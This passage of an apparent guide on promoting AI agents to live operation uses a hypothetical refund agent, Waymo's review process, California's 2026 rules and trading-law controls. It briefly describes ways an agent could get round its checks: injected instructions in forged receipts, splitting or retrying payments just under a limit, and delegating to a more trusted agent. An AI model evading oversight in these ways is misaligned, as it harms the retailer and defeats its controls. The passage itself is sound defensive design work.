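Tesla later made larger claims for the method. In October 2016, it announced that new cars would run self-driving software in the background, and that the records would help to show which accidents the software might have prevented and which it might have caused (Chapman, 2016, *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars*). Tesla wrote in a later letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing features this way and providing billions of miles of driving data. It also reported that it had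 not tested any car in autonomous mode on California's public roads in the year to November 2017.

Billions of miles in shadow mode do not count toward the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for showing that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers, because their figure refers to miles that the software drives itself. In shadow mode a person drives, so each decision the software makes starts from a position that the human driver chose. The data can show how often the software would have braked for a bridge, but not how often it would have crashed if it had driven the whole trip.

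The quoted parts of the letter describe the amount of data and contain no results. Tesla publishes collision rates for cars in actual use, but these don't show whether shadow mode predicted anything correctly. A letter on the website of Senator Markey's office urges the US road safety regulator to examine Tesla's safety claims and strengthen its data reporting rules. Tesla's example shows that shadow mode can work on a very large scale and answer a narrow question about braking, but it is weak evidence that a car can drive itself.

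### How long to run

Days are a poor measure of a shadow run, because some kinds of case hardly ever arrive. The refund agent's 18 days would bring these requests:

| Kind of request | Arrivals in 18 days | Highest failure rate still possible if the agent makes no errors | Time needed to rule out a rate above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 or less | 5,760 | 0.05% | 1 day |
| Honest, above $500 | 228 | 1.3% | 24 days |
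| Fraudulent, above $500 | 12 | 22% | 15 months |

A retailer that stopped after 18 days would know almost nothing about fraud, despite knowing a great deal about small claims. It should list the kinds of request before the run begins, set a minimum number for each, and continue until it reaches every minimum. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* likewise requires checks for separate groups of patients before a system may influence care. It also requires tests on difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, which might otherwise be too rare to appear.

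Fifteen months is too long to wait for fraudulent claims. The retailer can supplement the shadow run with simulated frauds and last year's recorded ones, although the records contain only frauds that someone detected. If the evidence is still too thin, the retailer can narrow the operating domain. Nobody can identify fraud in advance to exclude it, but the retailer can leave all claims above $500, which are only 4% of requests, to the staff. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a customer-support system with a similar division, in which routine steps can run with little human involvement but sending messages and making irreversible account changes require approval.

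The dates of a run still matter when the work varies by season. A run in October includes no requests about unwanted Christmas presents, so the retailer should extend it into January or plan another run for that month. The retailer also has to wait after the last request until its cut-off date for discovering wrong payments. If the team changes the prompt during the run, the count restarts from zero, although the old log remains useful for finding faults.

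## Deciding on promotion: criteria, approval and conditions

In the shadow run, the refund agent made 92 known mistakes in 6,000 requests, about half the staff's 182, but eight of them were serious errors, nearly three times the rate the retailer allows. In simulation the agent had seemed slightly safer than the staff, with an expected 3.9 serious errors a month against their five. Based on the shadow run, the expected number is about 13. The shadow run should count for more because its claims came from real customers and real fraudsters, but the retailer still has to reach one decision from all these results.

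### Hard gates and overall judgement

The retailer can use hard gates, setting a minimum for each criterion. A candidate that misses any minimum stays where it is, whatever its other results. The alternative is overall judgement, in which a group looks at all the results together and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Good results can then outweigh a bad one.

The refund agent can't be promoted because it fails the hard gate on serious errors. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the failure, because an agent whose true rate of serious errors was exactly at the limit would make eight or more in only about 1% of such runs.

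Reviewers using overall judgement could well approve the agent. At full volume, it would make about eight more serious errors a month than the staff, which would cost a little over $4,000 if each payment were only just above $500. It would also make about 160 fewer lesser mistakes. If those cost $30 each, avoiding them would save the retailer $4,800, before counting wages.

The calculation counts every serious error at the minimum cost, though a single one could cost $5,000. It also assumes that the error rate will stay the same after launch, when forgery becomes profitable. And somebody chose the $30 figure after seeing the results. The retailer fixed its limit before the test so that a calculation like this could not overturn it.

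Hard gates exclude some good candidates. Suppose a retailer sets twelve gates, and a good agent has a 5% chance of failing each one through bad luck. If the gates are independent, the agent has only a 54% chance of passing them all. The retailer can reduce this problem by testing for longer or, more cheaply, by loosening the limits.

Hard gates can also miss a pattern. An agent might narrowly pass the gates for wrong refusals, small overpayments and duplicate payments, yet do worse on all three than the previous version. No gate would stop it, but an experienced reviewer would suspect a common cause. Some evidence has no natural pass mark, such as an engineer's opinion of how easily a fraudster could hide instructions to the agent in a receipt.

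A sensible compromise is to keep hard gates for the few failures that the promotion gate exists to prevent, and to weigh all other results together. Reviewers may reject a candidate that passes every hard gate, but they may not approve one that fails any of them. The retailer will sometimes reject a good agent this way and have to pay for another test.

### What a pass rate conceals

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a simulation gate for agents in banks, insurers and hospitals. A language model marks each simulated case as a pass or a fail, and the share of passes determines the verdict. An agent that passes at least 95% of cases is "approved" and may go live. An agent that passes between 80% and 95% is "conditional", and an authorised person must review it before it goes live. Below 80%, the gate blocks the agent.

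This hard gate uses an average, so success in one kind of case can hide failure in another. In its earlier simulation, the refund agent made 105 serious errors in 3,000 requests. If it made no other mistakes, its pass rate was 96.5% and the gate would approve it, even though it paid one in ten fraudulent claims. Its 92 known mistakes in the shadow run give a pass rate of 98.5%, which again needs no human review. An agent that barely reached 95% on a representative sample might, at worst, make 500 serious errors a month, a hundred times as many as the staff.

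Tuan and Sanyal's own example shows the same weakness. At a Vietnamese bank, they ran an agent in shadow mode to screen new customers for money laundering. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Its pass rate was 93%, so the verdict would be conditional. If it had also handled eleven more ordinary customers correctly, the rate would have been 95% and the verdict would have been approved, with the fault still in place. Because the bank is liable for a missed match under Vietnamese law, a gate that fails an agent for missing even one would suit it better.

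Tuan and Sanyal write that the simulation gate flagged the faulty rule, but they also describe the gate as a proposed design, so we can learn little from the episode about how the two thresholds would work in regular use.

A pass rate also depends on which scenarios the test includes. The design requires scenarios that cover at least 95% of the applicable regulatory requirements. In the study, the best of four methods for generating scenarios covered 48.3% on average, and its scenarios exposed only 40% of the faults that the researchers planted in agents. An agent could therefore pass 95% of its scenarios because hardly any of them tested its weak point.

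The design includes rules that an agent must never break, such as a ban on telling a customer that the bank has reported them as suspicious. But the verdict formula uses only the pass rate. The retailer could keep a 95% threshold for general quality and add a separate limit on serious errors. That limit would block the refund agent.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, relies mainly on overall judgement. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes the company's review procedure. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company conducts this review before releasing a safety-relevant software update, expanding into a new area or introducing a new vehicle. The review has twelve criteria, which fall roughly into three kinds.

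| Kind | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Design and engineering | System safety | Whether engineers have found the hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and reduced those above the risk target |
| | Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how much harm would follow |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test, and how risky the unmet ones are |
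| Predicted driving | Collision avoidance testing | How the car responds when another road user creates a conflict, compared with a reference driver |
| | Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| | Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
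| | Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| | High-severity assessment | How well the tests cover situations likely to cause serious injury, and how the car does in them |
| Handling of known and new problems | Conservative severity estimates | Whether staff have dealt with every bug, judging each by its worst plausible outcome |
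| | Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed each remaining risk above "very low" and are resolving it on time |
| | Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers on the road and, if necessary, suspend the service |

The reference driver in Waymo's collision tests is a computer model of someone who is unimpaired and looking at the conflict. That is a higher standard than the average human driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. Each group of scenarios has its own minimum score, and Waymo keeps conflicts with other vehicles separate from conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. Good results with cars therefore can't make up for bad results with cyclists, but good and bad results within the same group can still offset each other.

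The impeded-progress criterion prevents a car from appearing safe just because it stops in uncertain situations. A limit on wrongly refused customers similarly prevents the refund agent from appearing safe just because it refuses uncertain requests.

Waymo sets or reconfirms the target for each criterion before every evaluation, but doesn't publish the numbers in this paper. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use. Without the numbers, an outsider can judge whether the procedure is sensible, but not whether its targets are strict. A careless company could publish an identical table of twelve criteria while using much weaker targets.

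The company doesn't combine the results into a single score because it knows of no sound way to do so for such different risks. According to Favarò and colleagues, no criterion dominates the others, and the criteria have no formal order of gates. They add that a single event can still block a release or restrict a running service, and that both have happened.

Overall judgement makes sense partly because the criteria overlap. A simulated crash with a cyclist can affect the results for predicted collisions, vulnerable road users and severe injuries, so if each criterion were a hard gate, one event could fail the car three times. The criteria also differ in maturity, and Waymo often uses a new one for information only before it counts towards approval. The drawback is that nobody outside Waymo can tell how far a car may miss a target before the company refuses to release it.

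### Three levels of approval, and approval with conditions

At Waymo, three levels of staff take part in the decision. Each evaluation method has an owner with the technical expertise to run it, who recommends targets and reports on how the new release did. A steering committee of senior technical and management leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then approves or rejects the release. The board also approves the targets beforehand, so the owners don't have the final say on them.

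Alongside these three levels, a separate team writes the safety case, which is the argument that the whole procedure, if staff follow it consistently, leads to acceptably safe releases. The team also looks for weaknesses in that argument. It is led by certified safety experts who had no part in developing or running the evaluation methods, since people who build a method may overlook its gaps. The owners of those methods check that the team has described them correctly, and another internal reviewer looks for bias.

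The Safety Board decides whether a release may operate and under what conditions. It can leave a new ability, such as driving in denser fog, out of the approved operating domain. It also sets how quickly the release spreads across the fleet and the maximum number of miles the fleet may drive. A mileage cap limits the harm if the predictions turn out wrong. If Waymo predicted two crashes per million miles and the cap were 500,000 miles, it would expect one crash before the approval had to be renewed. If the true rate were three times as high, the expected number would be three.

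The board also divides the miles among cities. The software has the same operating domain everywhere, but a limit on rainfall matters more in wetter cities, and the company may be less sure of the car's performance there.

The retailer has similar options, such as leaving all claims above $500 to the staff. An agent with that restriction would be a new candidate. The retailer also chose the $500 limit after seeing where the errors fell, so it should confirm the result on fresh requests, about 320 of which arrive within the limit each day. A payment cap would make serious errors impossible, so the new test would have to limit other things, such as the total of wrong payments and the number of honest customers the agent turns away.

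### California's rules of April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for self-driving vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, which California had previously kept off its roads.

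California requires a total of at least 100,000 test miles for light vehicles and a million for heavy ones before driverless deployment, according to the law firm Covington. Manufacturers of heavy vehicles may drive up to 400,000 miles of each test phase in other states if the conditions are comparable and they send California the same reports.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the manufacturer to describe its safety case, which must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The safety case must cover equipment faults, shortcomings in the intended design, AI-specific risks, cybersecurity and daily operation. It must also explain how remote staff help the cars and how the company investigates incidents.

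The DMV approves an application if it is complete and the manufacturer's testing satisfies the department that the risk is not unreasonable. According to Covington, the rules don't define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the department a good deal of discretion. The order of phases and the minimum mileage are hard gates, which a manufacturer must pass however strong its safety case. The final approval is an overall judgement, so the DMV can turn down a car after any number of miles.

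After approval, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes for which the manufacturer needs an amended permit:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new geographic area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

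Each amendment generally requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 further test miles for a light vehicle, or 250,000 for a heavy one.

A new version of the driving software is not on the list unless it changes one of these seven things. The permit therefore applies more to an operating domain than to a specific version of the system, and the manufacturer largely decides how thoroughly to test an update. The California DMV had proposed that manufacturers submit a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. It dropped the idea after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and the work burdensome, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The DMV can still ask for a description of the safety case whenever it needs one.

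The DMV can also demote a system. It may reduce the fleet's size, area or hours, or require a test driver in the car again. For more serious problems, it can suspend or revoke the permit, usually with 30 days' notice. It can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning that severe injury is substantially likely before an investigation could finish. The manufacturer may ask for a hearing, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The rules may change, since the California Teamsters union has promised to challenge them in court, according to Covington.

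### Fixed mileage or argued evidence?

A fixed mileage requirement is easy to check and the same for every company, and persuasive writing can't substitute for it. But it is weak evidence of safety because it falls far short of the hundreds of millions of miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated are needed to assess the rate of deaths.

California's rules require 50,000 miles of driving but set no maximum number of crashes. The manufacturer must hand over its records of collisions, hard braking and, for driverless systems, immobilised vehicles, and the department has to interpret them. The miles must cover the whole intended operating domain, but the rules set no minimum for driving at night or in rain, so a manufacturer could drive most of them on easy roads.

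A safety case can cover risks that test miles provide little evidence about, such as a rare sensor fault or a cyberattack. But its value depends on the reviewer's expertise, because a well-written argument can rest on a mistake that only a specialist would notice. This makes the DMV's option to bring in outside experts important. The DMV recognises several approaches to the safety of these systems, so it prescribes no single standard, and each manufacturer explains which approaches it used. The manufacturer also describes its evidence instead of submitting all of it.

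Even a simple count can mislead if it counts the wrong thing. California used to require a report each time someone switched off a test car's autonomous mode. The reports combined dangerous failures with precautionary takeovers, and a company could have improved its figure by telling its drivers to intervene less. The DMV decided that these reports offered no meaningful insight into safety. It now asks about failures that keep the system from driving reliably.

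A required amount of testing works best as a minimum that nobody can waive, combined with a written argument about the risks that testing can't measure. The retailer could require every candidate to handle 5,990 requests and also ask its builders for a written case about fraud, which is too rare for the test alone to cover.

### Promoting an AI agent one skill at a time

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose promoting AI agents separately for each skill. An agent might be allowed to write to customers on its own while a person still approves its payments. For each skill, the agent first only observes, then produces drafts in isolation, then proposes work for a person to approve, and finally acts by itself under monitoring.

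A person's permission is enough for the first move, from observing to drafting. After that, promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct in a window W of consecutive outputs:

ρ(W) = corrected outputs in W / all outputs in W

The agent moves up a stage if its latest window, Wₜ, meets these conditions:

- **The rate has fallen:** ρ(Wₜ) is lower than it was three windows earlier.
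- **The rate is low:** ρ(Wₜ) is at or below a fixed limit.
- **Quality is high enough:** if a validated scoring method exists, a required share of the outputs reaches the minimum score.
- **A person has agreed:** someone has authorised the promotion, and the system has recorded it.

The system demotes a skill automatically if the correction rate rises above a limit or the inputs become too unfamiliar. Requiring approval for promotion but not for demotion is sensible, because an unnecessary demotion takes some staff time, while a late one can lose the retailer money it won't get back.

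The condition that the correction rate must have fallen is harder to defend. An agent that never needs correcting can't meet it, because its rate is already zero. With windows of 100 outputs, an agent whose rate stays at 2% has about a 40% chance of meeting it each time by chance alone. The condition may be useful for an agent that is still learning, but for one that is already good, the result depends mostly on chance. A low limit on the correction rate would be enough.

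The correction rate has the same flaw as the simulation gate's pass rate. It is an average, so a reworded apology counts as much as a wrong payment of $5,000. If the refund agent makes a serious error in 1 in 750 requests, a window of 100 requests has an 88% chance of containing none. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate may also mean only that reviewers have stopped checking. Once the agent acts alone, people see fewer of its outputs and so correct fewer, which could keep the rate below the limit for demotion even as the work gets worse. To detect this, the retailer would have to keep checking a random sample.

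The evidence for the scheme is thin. Weber and Taneja ran a pilot in one professional field, with 40 to 60 prompts in each arm. A language model scored the answers on six qualities before any person had checked them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the agent received guidance based on an expert's methods. When the topics changed, the average fell only to 0.930, but that included a score of 0.770 for practical next steps. Changing how the system produced its answers brought the average back to 0.957.

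The pilot reports no confidence intervals or significance tests. More importantly, it measured answer quality and did not test the promotion rule, so it doesn't show whether agents that meet the four conditions do better afterwards than agents that don't.

### Who decides

Weber and Taneja state that an agent cannot promote itself. This rule makes practical sense because an agent that accepts a forged receipt will probably also report high confidence in that decision, so its self-assessment adds little where it matters most. Above 95%, Tuan and Sanyal's gate lets an agent go live on a language model's marks, without approval from a named person.

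The team that built the agent knows it best and should present the evidence. But the team has spent months on the project, may have promised a launch date or a saving, and rarely bears the consequences of the agent's errors. At the Vietnamese bank, a vendor that supplied the agent would have earned money from the launch, while the bank was liable for any sanctions match the agent missed. The bank should therefore make the decision, even if the vendor's engineers understand the agent better.

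Waymo separates the people who measure from those who approve, but all of them work for a company that needs its cars on the road. California gives one decision, whether to issue a permit, to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV still relies on information from manufacturers, so it requires them to sign their plans and reports under penalty of perjury and can suspend a permit if the information is misleading.

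Leaving the decision to someone who answers only for losses would be just as unwise. A fraud manager is blamed for every wrong payment but gets no credit for faster refunds, and so might reasonably refuse every agent. The retailer could let the builders present their results, ask the heads of fraud and customer service for written opinions, and have the finance director, who answers for both losses and wages, sign the decision. The signed record should identify the exact candidate, its result against each limit, the claims it may settle and the events that will trigger its demotion. The finance director should refuse to promote the present agent but allow a fresh test of a version that can pay no more than $500.

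## First live actions behind blocking risk gates

The new version of the refund agent, which can pay no more than $500, has passed its fresh test, and the finance director has approved it for 1% of requests, about 100 a month. Staff handle the rest. Mistakes in shadow mode were only logged, but the agent can now send money in error, and nobody reviews its payments first. The retailer therefore adds a blocking risk gate that each payment must pass before it is sent.

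### Building the gate

The agent should not hold the key to the payment service. It sends the gate a request, such as $62 for order 4417, and the gate pays with its own key if the request is within its limits. The gate runs as a separate program under an account that the agent can't use, so nothing a customer writes to the agent can change a limit. A limit in the agent's prompt lacks this protection, because text in a forged receipt might lead the agent to ignore it.

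*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from Amazon Web Services (AWS), puts checks both inside and outside the agent's own process. Quick checks inside the process, which AWS treats only as a first filter, look for known attack phrases, passwords and similar warning signs. A gateway outside the process then blocks any action that no policy expressly permits, and one prohibition overrides any number of permissions.

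The gate must also be the only way for the agent to spend the retailer's money. The one-cent test from the sandbox works here too, and a payment with the agent's own credentials should fail. Routes that bypass the payment service are easier to forget. If the agent can issue store credit, order a replacement sofa or email a customer a promise of $800, it can give away more than $500. The retailer has to either remove each of these abilities or put it behind the gate.

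The retailer's gate has three fixed limits:

| Limit | Example of what it stops |
|---|---|
| $500 for each refund | The agent misplaces a decimal point and orders $5,400 instead of $54 |
| $2,000 a day in total | A fault sends the agent through last year's closed orders, refunding each one |
| One refund per order, never above the price paid | A slow reply makes the agent send the same payment twice |

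The daily total has to include pending payments. Suppose the agent has paid out $1,600 today and two copies of it each request $400 at the same moment. If the gate counts a payment only once the bank confirms it, both requests appear to fit within the daily limit, and the day's total reaches $2,400. The gate should reserve the money when the request arrives, then release it if the payment fails.

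If the bank doesn't reply to a payment request, the gate should treat the money as spent until someone finds out what happened. If the gate can't complete a check, for example because the database with the day's total is down, it should refuse the payment and pass the case to staff. Refusing is safe here because the retailer can still pay the customer tomorrow. For a car at 60 miles an hour, refusing every command could cause a crash, so its builders need to define a safe fallback, such as slowing down and pulling over.

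The last part is a stop control, which should withdraw the gate's permission to pay, because asking the agent to stop works only if the agent complies. In AWS's design, an operator activates a single policy that blocks everything. This typically takes effect within seconds and doesn't require reinstalling the agent. The retailer should give the control to several people, including some outside the team that built the agent, and test it on an ordinary day. The retailer also needs a way to cancel payments that the bank has accepted but not yet sent.

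### Blocking or alerting?

Suppose the agent starts refunding last year's orders, issuing one $50 refund every second, and staff take ten minutes to respond to an alert. The retailer loses $30,000 if the check only sends alerts. With the daily limit, the gate blocks further refunds after 40 payments, which keeps the loss to $2,000.

An alert may also get no response. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm meant to enter a $58 million basket of shares but entered one worth $444 billion. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the order system produced 711 warnings. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which the trader dismissed. The trader didn't have to read them all first, because the window showed only 18 lines at a time. Orders worth $196 billion reached the firm's trading algorithm,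 which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges.

The people watching for such mistakes didn't catch it either. One team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts, and another team, covering for absent colleagues, failed to react to 284 more. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. The FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, pointed out that a hard block on the total value would have kept the whole basket off the market. Citigroup's New York desk had such a block. London had a hard limit for each stock, but had set it at $2 billion and cut it to $250 million only afterwards.

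Blocking also costs money, because a gate will sometimes stop a legitimate payment. Suppose a staff member needs ten minutes to sort out each false block, at a cost of $5. The retailer considers blocking every refund to a customer who has recently changed address. If this would stop 200 honest refunds and one $500 fraud a month, it would cost $1,000 to save $500, before counting annoyed customers. An alert might be better for that check. Blocking makes more sense for the $500 limit, because a single misplaced decimal point could cost as much as a thousand false blocks.

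False blocks can be very common when a gate has to judge more than an amount. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a gate for company agents that allows an action, refuses it or sends it to a person for review. It allows an action only if a rule permits it and the agent supplies the required evidence, such as an approved change request. Actions that match no rule go to a person. The researchers tested the gate on 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law. Two human reviewers, who agreed on every case, would have allowed 80. The gate sent 30 of those 80 to a person unnecessarily, but allowed none of the other 70.

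A language model did better on the same cases. It too approved nothing it shouldn't have, and it sent only one permitted action to a person for review. But zero wrong approvals in 70 cases is consistent with a true rate as high as 4.2%, and a customer can write text that influences a language model. The retailer could use a language model to sort the cases waiting for review and keep its dollar limits in ordinary code, which can apply them exactly.

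### Introducing the gate, and tying it to stages

A gate that blocks honest refunds on its first day will quickly become unpopular. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest introducing one in four steps:

1. **Observe:** the gate records actions without judging them.
2. **Shadow:** it decides what it would have done, and reviewers compare this with what people actually did.
3. **Selective enforcement:** it enforces rules for actions that staff understand well and sends unclear ones to a person.
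4. **Broad enforcement:** it covers more kinds of action once staff know how many reviews this creates and how to handle incidents.

The retailer can complete the first two steps before the agent pays anybody by running its staff's payments through the gate for a month. If the gate would have refused 300 correct refunds, the retailer can fix the rule while nobody is waiting for money. The gate stops nothing during these steps, so the agent must not act alone behind it. Before launch, an engineer should also request $500 and $501, use up the day's allowance and disconnect the database, checking each time that the gate responds correctly.

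In AWS's design, the gate's policies depend on the agent's record. A score from 0 to 100, based on the agent's last 50 actions, determines its tier.

| AWS tier | Score | What the agent may do | Nearest stage for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list | Shadow mode |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with a person approving high-risk actions | Approval mode |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review | Limited live operation |
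| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards | Full live operation |

Every agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must stay five points above the bottom of the next tier for a full 50-action window. It moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a floor, even if its overall score is good. An agent that delegates work is limited to the lowest tier in the chain, so an agent on probation can't get around its limits by asking a trusted agent to pay.

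The quick demotion is useful, but 50 actions are far too few to show that serious errors are rare; at full volume, the refund agent completes that many in less than four hours. AWS mentions a sustained score in its promotion rules but no human approval, and it reports no results from live use. The retailer could use such a score to remove permissions but still require a full test and a signature before granting more. Since no refund agent needs to pay out a million dollars, even the highest tier should have a payment limit.

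### Trading law

Trading firms were using blocking gates long before AI agents existed, and the law in both the United States and the EU now requires them. Before 2010, some American brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks, which traders called "naked" access. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains Rule 15c3-5 of the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes an example of the danger. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

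Rule 15c3-5 banned naked access by requiring brokers to have controls designed to reject orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*). With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these controls, so a customer can't loosen a limit. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

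Before the rule took effect, some firms wanted to count only completed trades toward the limit. The SEC refused because a fast program can commit a firm to a lot of money before the first trade goes through. It did let firms discount orders that were unlikely to be filled, provided they kept checking their estimates. Other firms worried that a check for duplicates would reject genuine orders. The SEC kept the check but told brokers to take each customer's trading habits into account.

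A broker with a customer on five exchanges may also find it hard to keep a running total. The SEC's solution is to divide the limit, so that a customer with $1 million of credit gets $200,000 at each exchange. The broker can't move an unused part from one exchange to another, which wastes some of the allowance, but the total stays within the limit even if the five checks share no data. The retailer could likewise divide its $2,000 between card refunds and bank transfers.

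The SEC let each broker set its own limits, and a limit can be too high to be of any use, like Citigroup's $2 billion per stock. The rule was already in force in 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour.

EU law also covers how a trading algorithm is launched. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires firms to test algorithms in an environment separate from the one used for live trading. A person chosen by senior management must then authorise the launch and any substantial update later. Before launch, the firm must limit the number of different securities the algorithm trades, the number of exchanges it trades on, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of its positions. The preamble calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at the start, even if the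 algorithm has already worked well on another exchange. For the refund agent, this would mean starting again with low limits when the retailer opens a shop in a new country.

Once the algorithm is live, RTS 6 requires a firm to block orders outside its limits and to be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once. If an algorithm repeats its strategy more than a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Alerts must appear within five seconds, and someone independent of the trader must also monitor the trading. A firm may override a block only for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have checked the trade and a designated person has authorised it. The European Commission also requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market and to have a plan for the positions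 it leaves behind.

RTS 6 therefore contains most of a promotion gate, but these provisions do not set a minimum number of tests or a maximum error rate. A firm could meet the requirement for preset limits by setting very loose ones.

In its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, reports that most firms use pre-trade controls, but that the way they set and govern them varies and is not always robust. ESMA doesn't count a block as hard if a trader can override it alone. It also warns that an algorithm can split a large order into small ones that each pass the limit, so it expects firms to check the original order, the pieces and the running total. A refund agent could similarly split a $620 claim into two $310 refunds, so the retailer's gate has to add up all refunds on an order.

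### What the first hundred requests can show

A month at 1% of traffic, or 100 requests, is a good test for gross faults. A fault that affects 5% of cases has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of showing up at least once. But at that rate, the retailer would need 60 months to reach the 5,990 requests that its test for serious errors requires.

| Share of traffic | Requests a month | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 case in 20 | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 case in 2,000 | Time to reach 5,990 requests |
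|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99.4% | 5% | 60 months |
| 10% | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 39% | 6 months |
| 50% | 5,000 | over 99.9% | 92% | 5 weeks |

A first month without incidents is therefore a reason to expand to 10%, where the agent will encounter more kinds of cases. But it is very little evidence that serious errors are rare, so that evidence has to come mostly from the earlier tests.

In the meantime, the daily limit prevents the agent from losing more than $2,000 in a day, whatever it does. It could still lose $60,000 in a 30-day month if it reached the limit every day and nobody stepped in. With three or four requests a day, none above $500, the agent should hardly ever come near $2,000. If it does reach the limit, the gate should stay closed the next morning until a named person has found out why, much as RTS 6 requires firms to switch certain trading algorithms back on by hand.

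The limit will have to rise with the traffic. If the average refund is $60, refunds on 10% of requests would total about $2,000 a day, and the gate would regularly turn away honest customers in the afternoon. Raising the limit should need the same approval as raising the share of traffic, because a higher limit increases what the retailer can lose.

### Evidence hidden by the gate

The payments that the gate refused are the useful evidence of what the agent would do without the $500 limit, because a clean record with the limit in place can't show this.

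Suppose the agent has handled 1,000 live requests and made no serious errors, but the gate has refused three payments above $500. A reviewer finds that one was an honest claim for $540, which the agent should have passed to staff. The other two were misplaced decimal points. Without the gate, the retailer would have paid them, so it should count them as serious errors. The serious error rate is then 1 in 500, four times the limit the retailer set from its staff's record. A manager who looked only at the accounts would see no serious errors that month and might well propose removing the $500 limit.

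The retailer should count a request once even if the agent tries to pay it five times. It should also check whether the agent responds to a refusal by passing the case to staff, as it should, or by trying $499 to get around the gate.

A month without refused payments may not show that the agent can be trusted with a higher limit. The agent receives only claims of up to $500, so it hasn't been tested on a forged receipt for a $900 coat. If its prompt mentions the limit, it may also avoid larger payments only for that reason. AWS's gateway hides forbidden tools from the agent, which makes misuse less likely, but then no one can tell from the log whether the agent would have used them.

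To learn about larger claims, the retailer can keep the agent in shadow mode for the 400 or so claims above $500 that arrive each month, while the agent pays the smaller ones. Staff decide the large claims, and reviewers compare their decisions with the agent's as before. After about 15 months, the agent would have seen 6,000 large claims, including about 300 frauds. The retailer may prefer never to lift the $500 limit, since 96% of requests are below it.

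ESMA recommends that firms record how often each control triggers, to judge whether the limits suit the business. A limit that triggers every day may be too tight, while one that never triggers may be too loose, unnecessary or broken. Deliberately sending a $501 request every week would test whether a $500 limit still works.

### When to stop and how to expand

The retailer should write its stopping rules before launch, as it did its pass criteria. Some events should stop the agent immediately, such as a payment that bypassed the gate or a $5,000 payment that the gate refused. For ordinary mistakes, the retailer should set the number that will stop the agent.

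In shadow mode the agent made mistakes in about 1.5% of requests, so one or two in the first 100 would be normal. If the retailer stops the agent at the fourth mistake, an agent working as before has about a 7% chance of being stopped in the first month. If a new fault adds mistakes in another 5% of cases, that chance rises to about 90%. Raising the limit to five mistakes reduces the chance of a false alarm to 2%, but it also reduces the chance of catching the fault to 79%. The fault will almost certainly appear at least once within the month, but a reviewer may well take the first case for one of the usual mistakes.

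These figures assume that someone checks all 100 decisions, which is manageable at this volume, and that the retailer waits to expand until its cut-off date for discovering wrong payments.

Reversible actions should come first. The agent could begin by asking customers for photographs, where a mistake wastes a few minutes. Next it could issue store credit, which the retailer can cancel if the customer hasn't spent it, and then small card refunds. The retailer can also hold a payment for a day before sending it, so that staff have time to cancel it. Customers wait a day longer, but early on that is probably worth it.

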